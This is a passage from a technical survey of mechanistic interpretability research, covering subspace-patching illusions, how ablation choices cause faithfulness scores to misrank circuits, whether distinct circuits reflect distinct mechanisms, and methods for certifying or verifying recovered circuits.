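The patch along (1, 1)/√2 turns a difference in the unused coordinate into a change in the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common in MLP layers, because the matrix that maps a layer's hidden activations to the residual stream has a large null space, so many directions have no effect on later layers. On the IOI task, DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues' analysis implies that this layer contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues also suggest that dormant pathways explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that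 doesn't store it. They found another direction for the same position information and confirmed its role with further experiments, so they don't reject subspace patching altogether.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024, arguing that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Whether a pathway is dormant also depends on how one describes the network. In the example, one can use the two diagonals instead of the two coordinates. Both diagonals differ between the inputs, and their effects of 1 and −1 cancel. On this description nothing is dormant, and the patch interrupts one of two opposing pathways. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain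 pathways that cancel perfectly. On either description, the patch alone doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction.

In the preprint *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally when a part has a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole activation, as 1 and −1 add up to 0 in the example. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. This is true whether the pathways are called dormant or cancelling.

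They trace most of the excess to the training objective. Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the patch makes the desired answer more probable. In six small models judging film reviews, patching along the direction DAS found in the last state before the output moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Inside the network, DAS often found effects where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Training DAS to match the network's own effect removed most of the excess.

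So a larger effect isn't better evidence that researchers have found the right direction. An effect of the right size isn't proof either, because Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to produce an effect of that size. Copying the whole activation is a useful comparison, but it can have zero effect when the effects of two real pathways cancel.

### How a faithfulness score can rank circuits wrongly

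A faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit at once. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that the scores depend on how researchers make the replacement. The preprint *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the worse of two equally large circuits can get the better score.

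In an invented example, head J adds 3g to the logit difference, where g is a signal from outside the circuit that is always 1 in the intact network. Head K adds 1 regardless of g. The full model's logit difference is 4. Mean ablation leaves g at 1, so the circuit {J} reaches 3 and {K} reaches 1. Zero ablation sets g to 0, so {J} falls to 0 while {K} stays at 1. Switching from mean to zero ablation therefore changes which circuit comes closer to the full model.

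Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores:

- Faithfulness is how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's, measured by KL divergence on 100 prompts with resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation.
- Behaviour is how often the circuit gives the full model's answer on 100 different prompts, always with resampling. For Greater-Than, it is how often the answer is correct.

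They call it misranking when the circuit that behaves worse has the higher faithfulness. Their simplest test used a published 24-edge circuit that completes Python documentation. They made 30 variants, each with one edge swapped for an edge outside the circuit, and compared each variant with the original. Misranking occurred in 11 of the 30 comparisons with resampling, 10 with mean ablation, and 23 with zero ablation.

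Misranking was also common among circuits found by search methods. The table below gives the share of misranked pairs on four language-model tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss in behaviour among those pairs, in percentage points. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
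| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Picking a circuit at random would misrank at most half of the pairs, so some of these scores are little better than chance. Changing the formula didn't help much. With resampling, the overall rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

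But the errors under resampling are mostly small. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers in 300, and chance differences between the two sets of prompts could reverse such close rankings. The two scores also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 40%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 49% is much closer to the full model in KL divergence than one that gives "Mary" 95% (0.02 compared with 0.56), but it answers "John". Some misrankings may therefore not be caused by the intervention.

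The higher rates under mean and zero ablation are harder to explain this way. But Geng and colleagues always measure behaviour with resampling, so these rates show only that different ablations rank circuits differently, not which ranking is right. Networks with known circuits provide a more independent check. On one of ten such tasks, zero ablation scored a worse candidate above the known circuit in 129 of 180 comparisons. In those cases, the candidate matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

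But zero ablation worked better than resampling in Conmy and colleagues' compiled transformers, so resampling isn't always the right choice. Even within Geng and colleagues' data, the worst ablation varied by task. When they compared edited IOI circuits with the original, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation 3.9%. For pairs of edited Greater-Than circuits, mean ablation misranked 6.2% and zero ablation 53.4%.

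To test whether the replaced signals cause misranking, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. They had divided the connections into groups, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups was enough.

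This shows that the surrounding signals can decide which circuit gets the higher score. It is weaker evidence that those signals caused the original errors, because Geng and colleagues ran no matched controls and a close ranking has many chances to flip in 50 attempts. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses.

Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should also identify the outside signals a circuit depends on. For the invented circuit {J}, researchers would then report that head J contributes 3 to the logit difference only when g is 1.

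## Do different circuits in a language model mean different mechanisms?

Two searches on the same language model can return faithful circuits that share few edges. The model may then have two mechanisms for the task, or it may have one mechanism that both circuits describe. Researchers can compare the circuits in three ways:

- Edge overlap is the share of edges that the circuits have in common, as measured by the Jaccard index.
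- Functional transfer is how well a circuit found on one set of inputs performs on another set.
- Representations are interchangeable if activations from one kind of input can replace those from another kind and have the same effect on the output.

The answers can differ. Circuits may share few edges and transfer perfectly, or share most of their edges and fail to transfer.

### Copying rare and common words

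In the preprint *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues varied only how common the words in a prompt were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target, whether the words are rare or common. The researchers drew three datasets from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on every dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

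In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for circuits from the same band. In all five models, the gap between these two figures was statistically reliable but no larger than 0.03. Someone who ran one search per band would not see the low overlap within bands, and might conclude that the model processes rare and common words differently.

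To test transfer, Makou and colleagues started with a core of the edges found in all five conditions, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. The smallest model had the lowest transfer, at 81%. The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. In every model, though, the gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test probably added back all of the circuit's other edges. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer, but is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

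The strict core retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. We would expect this if several edges can serve the same function and each search keeps different ones.

Transfer was less even than the averages suggest. In Pythia-1.4B, rare-word circuits were 92.1% accurate on common words, but common-word circuits were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Their second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, supports this explanation because rare-word circuits weren't systematically larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. At least 94% of the benefit transferred between the bands matched for word length.

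### Could the tests have detected a difference?

The interchange test used the full model and didn't depend on any circuit. Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target. In models above 70 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

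These figures are for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the other two. By then the model may already have computed its answer, so the swap may only have moved that answer from one prompt to another. Two different mechanisms would pass this test if they encoded their answers in the same format.

The positive control is more informative. The researchers trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not table recall, while removing MLPs did the opposite. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and the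 edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the procedure can detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. Mechanisms in a trained language model may share more components and be harder to separate.

The experiment rules out strong specialisation by word frequency, but weak specialisation remains possible. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for a circuit on its own band, and could easily miss anything smaller. It found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute these to resampling ablation, because the advantage wasn't statistically significant with mean ablation and nearly vanished with zero ablation. But the three largest models barely worked with zero ablation. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, larger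 than with resampling but more variable.

### Keeping an edge or keeping its source

The result of a faithfulness test also depends on which activations the researcher leaves intact. Suppose a head has edges to 200 later components, and the circuit includes three of those edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps the head's clean activation on those three edges and corrupts it on the other 197. Source-level evaluation keeps it clean on all 200, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

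For the strict core in Pythia-1.4B, this choice raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. In the smallest model, it raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at the level of sources or whole components.

Source-level evaluation is reasonable for testing claims about which heads matter, but not claims about how they are connected. If two circuits select different edges from the same heads, the source-level test runs the same subnetwork for both, so they get the same score.

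### Searching for circuits that share few edges

Ordinary searches return different circuits by accident. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a peer-reviewed ICML paper, looked for them on purpose. They used DiscoGP, a search method that gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e and trains these numbers by gradient descent. Edges with low numbers switch off, and their activations become zero. The training minimises

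fidelity loss + λ_s · sparsity loss + λ_c · completeness loss + λ_o · overlap loss

The completeness loss rewards circuits whose removal leaves the model unable to do the task. The overlap loss is Chen and colleagues' addition:

overlap loss = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges of circuits already found

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and σ maps l_e to a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the edge is more likely to stay on. Reusing an old edge therefore adds a penalty, which pushes the search toward other edges.

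For IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Without the overlap loss, the circuits from two runs overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other sets of tasks, the pairs found with the overlap loss overlapped by 5% to 11%, and nearly all the circuits were more than 90% accurate.

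The two IOI circuits differ mainly in how their components are connected. Each contains around 70% of the model's heads and MLPs, and the overlap between the two sets is 64%.

Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are alternative mechanisms, already active when the model runs normally. One of their own measurements makes this kind of redundancy doubtful.

Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent route, it should have kept the model working. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when the first is gone.

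The number of circuits also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. With Edge Pruning, another search method based on gradient descent, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when circuits only had to choose the right one of two names, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter requirement keeps edges that have more to do with the model's general output than with the task. They may be right, but the difference also means that much of the variety comes from requiring only the right choice between two names.

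### A circuit with three edges

After 20 searches with the overlap loss, the IOI circuits shared only 11 edges. These 11 edges alone still gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest working subset of these edges and found a chain of three with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output.

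Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The chain provides the information the head copies but not the information that directs its attention, so the head probably attends equally to every token. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head would then lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the full model, the same head makes the right answer less likely. If this reading is correct, the three edges can do the task by themselves, but in a very different way from the full model.

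Chen and colleagues also tested whether the three edges are necessary. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one edge from the full model, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the further damage from removing a second must come from other paths that use the same edges.

Removing all three edges from the circuits they had already found lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. A new search on the full set of sentences, with the three edges excluded, found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They then split the sentences by whether the right name comes first or second, searched each half separately, and found sparse circuits that worked without the three edges. They conclude that no edge is essential once one accounts for the task's structure. But if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed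 by giving the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. The circuits for the two halves may therefore solve an easier task.

### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and there are so many subsets of edges that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same total. Their theorem needs three main assumptions:

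1. Each edge adds a separate term to the residual stream, and the model has no normalisation layers.
2. Each edge has a nearly fixed effect on the logits, whichever other edges the circuit keeps.
3. The model's top answer leads by at least γ, and pruning changes every logit by less than γ/2, so the top answer stays the same.

The second assumption is doubtful for IOI, where removing groups of heads together has very different effects from removing them separately. The third assumption, that pruning changes the logits very little, is much of what one would like to prove. Counting can show that two circuits give nearly the same logits, but both could be wrong in the same way. The theorem relies on the third assumption to show that they agree with the full model.

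The counting step also applies only to small sets of sentences. The proof treats each head and MLP as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. Even if each logit could take only two distinguishable values, the step would guarantee that some circuits give the same logits only when there are fewer than 156 logits in total, or fewer than 78 sentences with two logits each. The searches are much better evidence for the variety of circuits than the theorem.

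### One circuit that combines several mechanisms

A search can also make the opposite error and return one circuit where the model has several mechanisms. In the preprint *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

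| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture looks like a good explanation of both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. It is largely the two circuits put together, which can't be seen from its faithfulness score.

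To see whether the same thing happens within one task, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

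Every circuit in this comparison had the same share of edges, so size doesn't explain the one-way transfer here, though it may for rare and common words. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. They consider the seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

Even those pairs are inconclusive, because the search returned only one circuit for each variant. A variant may have many faithful circuits, only some of which work on other variants. A good control would be to find many circuits for the same variant and check whether any of them transfers.

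### Sorting the prompts first

If examples of one task use different mechanisms, averaging their edge scores can produce a circuit that describes none of those mechanisms. Rai and colleagues therefore compute edge scores for each example, group examples with similar scores, and find a circuit for each group. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion examples in GPT-2 small, this method produced seven groups, none of which contained examples of both tasks.

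Within single tasks, the method was less reliable. For the seven pairs of variants that didn't transfer, it mostly separated the variants, and in four cases the circuits of different groups clearly worked on different variants. The same was true of random groups in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses.

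In another preprint, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits fell into families according to the wording of the sentence, but in Gemma-2 2B, English IOI circuits didn't group by template. When the researchers gave Gemma-2 2B the task in several languages, the circuits did group by language. Most of the same heads and MLPs were active in all the languages, but the signals they passed on differed. As Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another, so the families may or may not be separate mechanisms.

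A model can use the same components for differently worded prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports attention heads that do the same job whether the prompt gives instructions or examples. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes words related to cities in both kinds of prompt about capitals. In prompts about products and their makers, the same head promotes words related to companies.

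### Which tests can separate the possibilities?

Edge overlap is poor evidence of whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Circuits for copying transferred well with an overlap of 0.37, while the pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. Circuits for entirely different tasks can also share many components. Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that such circuits have a common core made up mostly of MLPs, and that the size of this core depends on the method used to score components.

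Transfer tests are better, but a circuit that combines two mechanisms will transfer to inputs that use either one. For example, the circuit found on the mixture of addition and entity binding would pass a transfer test on both tasks. High transfer is therefore good evidence for a single mechanism only if each search used examples that the model processes in the same way. Sorting the prompts first could help check this.

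Swapping activations can show that two kinds of input share an intermediate step, if the researcher swaps the activations for that step rather than those for the finished answer. For the copying task, this could mean swapping the signal that determines which word a later head copies.

Selective ablation is the most direct test, but its design depends on what "several mechanisms" means. If different inputs use different mechanisms, removing the components of one should damage only the inputs that use it, as it did in the transformers trained on two cues. If two mechanisms process the same input in parallel, removing either one should leave the behaviour largely intact, and removing both should break it. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't done the second test, so their results can't exclude parallel routes for copying. Chen and colleagues' circuits don't behave like parallel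 routes, because removing just one broke the model.

The results of all three studies are compatible. Changing how common a word is doesn't change what copying requires, so it makes sense that the circuits transferred. Answering a question about the eighth object may well require different steps from answering one about the first. And for a single set of sentences, a model with thousands of edges can contain many subgraphs that produce the right name.

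The interpretations in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are harder to reconcile, although Niu is an author of both. GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for IOI if a mechanism is any subgraph that can do the task by itself. But if a mechanism is what the model does on an ordinary run, the searches haven't shown that the model has more than one for the same sentence, and the three-edge circuit may not be a mechanism.

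## What can be guaranteed about a recovered circuit?

A faithfulness score covers only the inputs and replacement activations that researchers tested, and an overlap score covers only the datasets they tested. Some recent methods provide guarantees that extend beyond the tested cases. Each guarantee holds some conditions fixed and lets others vary within stated limits.

### Stability by voting

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, a peer-reviewed ICML paper, start with any circuit search and any dataset. The network and the search stay fixed. The dataset may change by up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Their procedure has three steps:

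1. Delete each example with probability p, independently of the others, and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times. A component's vote is the share of runs in which the search selects it.
3. Choose a threshold τ, such as 0.95. Certify a component as in the circuit if its vote is reliably above τ, and as out if its vote is reliably below 1 − τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

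"Reliably" refers to a statistical test, corrected for the number of components, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying any component wrongly. The number of edits covered is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the search receives the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore lower a vote by at most 1 − pʳ. A vote above τ stays above one half if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, one edit could lower a vote from 0.95 to 0.55. Two edits could lower it by 0.64, which would take it below one half, so the guarantee covers only one edit (r = 1).

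This argument guarantees only that a vote stays on the same side of one half, so the edits can't reverse the majority vote for a certified component. Anani and colleagues' theorem makes the stronger claim that a certified component stays certified after the edits, which would require its vote to stay above τ. Their proof doesn't establish this, and it isn't true of every search. Suppose a search selects a component unless one particular example is present. On a dataset without that example, the vote is 100%. Swapping it in lowers the vote to 60%, because the deletion step removes the example 60% of the time. Most runs still select the component, but 60% is below τ, so the procedure abstains and the component drops out.

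### How the certified circuits performed

In ResNet-101, an image classifier, Anani and colleagues searched for one circuit per class, such as "African crocodile", using 50 images each and r = 1. At their best size, the certified circuits kept 34% of the channels and were 95% accurate, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and were 83% accurate. These accuracies were measured only on images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always answered "African crocodile" would score 100%. On photographs selected to fool image classifiers, the full network was 7% accurate and the certified circuits were 94% accurate, so they disagreed on at least 87% of the photographs. The circuits may detect their classes well, but they don't reproduce the network's behavior on these photographs.

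The search in GPT-2 small used EAP-IG on 100 prompts per task. The certified IOI circuit kept 12.9% of the edges (about 4,200), while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit kept 30%. Both circuits gave the right name every time. The guarantee for the certified circuit covered nine edits.

For Greater-Than, the reported r was 50, which is suspiciously large for 100 prompts. A mixture of 50 Greater-Than prompts and 50 prompts from any other task is within 50 edits of both tasks' datasets. An edge can't have a majority both for and against it on that mixture, so an edge certified as part of the circuit for Greater-Than could never be certified as outside the circuit for the other task under the same settings. The deletion probability was 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none in 37% of runs, so the votes depend heavily on what the search returns when it has no data.

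The procedure adds little computation to searches that average a score over examples, because the software can compute each example's scores once and reuse them. A thousand runs on ResNet-101 took only 2.4 times as long as one. A search such as ACDC, in which each test depends on earlier removals, would probably have to start again for each run.

Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds and found a mean overlap of 0.973. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.8 threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggested for calling a circuit stable, because the seeds changed only the random deletions, while the threshold is for bootstrap resamples. A bootstrap resample of 50 images omits about 18 of them, far more than the single edit that the guarantee covers.

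### Faithfulness over a continuous range

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* holds the network and the circuit fixed and gives guarantees about faithfulness. It defines two kinds of robust circuit:

- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from a given image. The activations outside the circuit have fixed values, for example zero.
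- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a given input stays within δ of the network's for all the outside activations that the network can produce on inputs in a region.

Such a region contains infinitely many points, so no sample can cover it. Network verification instead bounds the values each layer can take, using the bounds on the layer before, until it has bounds on the output. To compare a circuit with its network, the method joins a copy of the circuit to the network, forming one larger network, so that the verifier can bound the difference between their outputs.

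The experiments used four small image networks with 8 to 72 components and a separate circuit search for each batch of three images. When a greedy search checked faithfulness on sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% of its circuits were input-robust, depending on the network. When the same search used the verifier, all of its circuits were input-robust and slightly larger. On MNIST, they averaged 15.8 of the 31 neurons instead of 12.6.

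Finding circuits with these guarantees takes much longer. The MNIST search took about ten minutes per circuit instead of a third of a second, and patching-robust circuits in the largest network took about 90 minutes each. Verifiers still don't work well on transformers, so guarantees of this kind aren't yet available for circuits in language models like GPT-2.

### Four grades of minimality

A guarantee that a circuit is minimal can mean four things, each stronger than the one before. In the table, n is the number of components in the network, and a check is one test of whether a candidate circuit is faithful.

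| Grade | What must hold for a faithful circuit | Checks needed to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks it. | about log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it. | up to about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it. | n, if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components. | up to 2ⁿ by trying every subset |

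Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham introduced quasi-minimality in 2025, in a study of the computational complexity of circuit discovery. A quasi-minimal circuit is faithful and contains at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. They find one by binary search, which puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the rest is faithful, the search removes more, and if not, it puts some back. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes 15 checks, while finding a locally minimal circuit can take up to 528 million. But the result may contain thousands of useless edges, since only one edge has to be indispensable.

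*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a small network to show how a greedy search can go wrong. The network's input x lies between 0 and 1. Its units are v1 = ReLU(x), v2 = ReLU(x) and v3 = x, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. The output is v1 − v2 + v3, which equals x. Ablating a unit sets its value to zero.

| Units kept | Output | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
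| v1, v2, v3 | x | yes |
| v1, v2 | 0 | no |
| v1, v3 | 2x | no |
| v2, v3 | 0 | no |
| v1 | x | yes |
| v2 | −x | no |
| v3 | x | yes |

Removing any one unit breaks the output, so greedy pruning stops immediately and keeps all three. That circuit is locally minimal, even though {v1} or {v3} alone is enough to reproduce the output. Both of these smaller circuits are cardinally minimal, so even the strongest grade of minimality doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. Testing a wider range of inputs would distinguish them, because at x = −1 the network and {v3} output −1, but {v1} outputs 0.

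### When a greedy search is enough

Greedy pruning fails in this example because {v3} is faithful and {v1, v3} is not. Faithfulness is called monotone if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that if faithfulness is monotone, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

It also proves that, under two conditions, faithfulness is monotone if a circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust. The region for patching must include the region for inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one that some single input can produce. The second condition is hard to meet and fails whenever activations fill a disc, as in the example from Grant and colleagues.

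It also fails in the three-unit network, where all the units have the same value on any input between 0 and 1, so a state with v1 = 0.2 and v2 = 0.7 never occurs. If we allow such states as replacements, the omitted units no longer cancel, and only the full network passes. The test then gives a unique answer, but it relies on states that the network never enters on its own.

If faithfulness is monotone, one can also look for the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose joint removal breaks the network. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding it is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, though existing solvers can often find it. Considering only small blocking sets gives a lower limit on the circuit's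 size. On MNIST, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, some greedy circuits matched this limit, so no smaller circuit could have been faithful.

### Confidence bounds that allow for peeking

For language models, researchers usually estimate an average score from a sample of tests. They may stop testing when the average looks good, or choose later tests based on earlier results. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of tests in advance, so in these cases it overstates how certain the estimate is.

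The preprint *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average score with a stated probability. The circuit, the score (a number from 0 to 1) and the intended mixture of inputs and interventions stay fixed, but the number of tests may depend on the results.

A simple version divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible stopping points. The interval after n tests may be wrong with probability δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The interval extends to either side of the observed average by

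√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

For δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, this is 0.070. The corresponding bound for a number of tests fixed in advance is 0.030.

Another version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It tests whether the true average could be m by considering a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money. After each test, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ(score − m), where the gambler may choose λ using only earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 therefore rules out m with 95% confidence. If every score is 0.97, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the money grows by 3.5% per test and passes 20 after 88 tests.

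Researchers can also direct the tests toward likely failures. They then weight each score by the test's probability under the original mixture divided by the probability with which it was actually chosen, so the average still estimates agreement on the original mixture. The weighting keeps the bounds valid, but in Asiaee's experiments directed testing needed more tests than random sampling. Certifying that a simplified MNIST network agreed with the original on at least 90% of tests took a median of 3,800 tests when past failures guided the choice and 1,217 when tests were chosen at random. Showing that another simplified network's agreement was below 70% took 118 guided tests or 88 random ones.

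Asiaee applied the betting method to five IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads. The score measured how much of the gap between corrupted and clean runs a circuit recovered when Asiaee denoised its heads. Asiaee certified that all five circuits recover at least 95% of the gap on average, after 357 to 1,545 tests.

This certificate gives no reason to prefer one of the five. Even a circuit of three name movers passes, because denoising these late heads also restores the effects of earlier heads. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as exactly 100%, which hides overshooting. Because the bound is on an average, the circuit may still fail badly on rare sentences, which a verified circuit can't do within its region.

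The certificate also applies only to the chosen mixture of interventions. One simplified MNIST network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says the method addresses how to estimate a quantity reliably but leaves open whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Earlier hypothesis tests

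Two years before, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had proposed three strict tests for a finished circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other on a random input.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
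- Minimality: removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to it.

They applied these tests to six published circuits. The two built into synthetic models behaved as expected. Of the four found in trained transformers, the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, passed two tests, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits barely changed how well they approximated the model.

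Passing these tests is weaker evidence than one of Asiaee's certificates. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass because the sample was too small to reveal a problem. Asiaee's method certifies a circuit only when there is enough evidence in its favour. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit would pass if its logit difference were far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it can miss groups of edges that cancel, like v1 and v2 above.

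Shi and colleagues also proposed more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit that beats 90% of random circuits of the same size is unlikely to be an arbitrary subgraph, but many other circuits could do the same.

### Why a certified circuit may be one of many

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Minimality | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | measured only | majority votes proved stable for up to r edits to the dataset | size measured only | no |
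| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | proved over a continuous region | no guarantee for the search | proved, with extra conditions for the stronger grades | no |
| Asiaee | confidence bound on an average | no | no | no |
| Shi and colleagues | statistical tests | no | statistical test of single edges | no |

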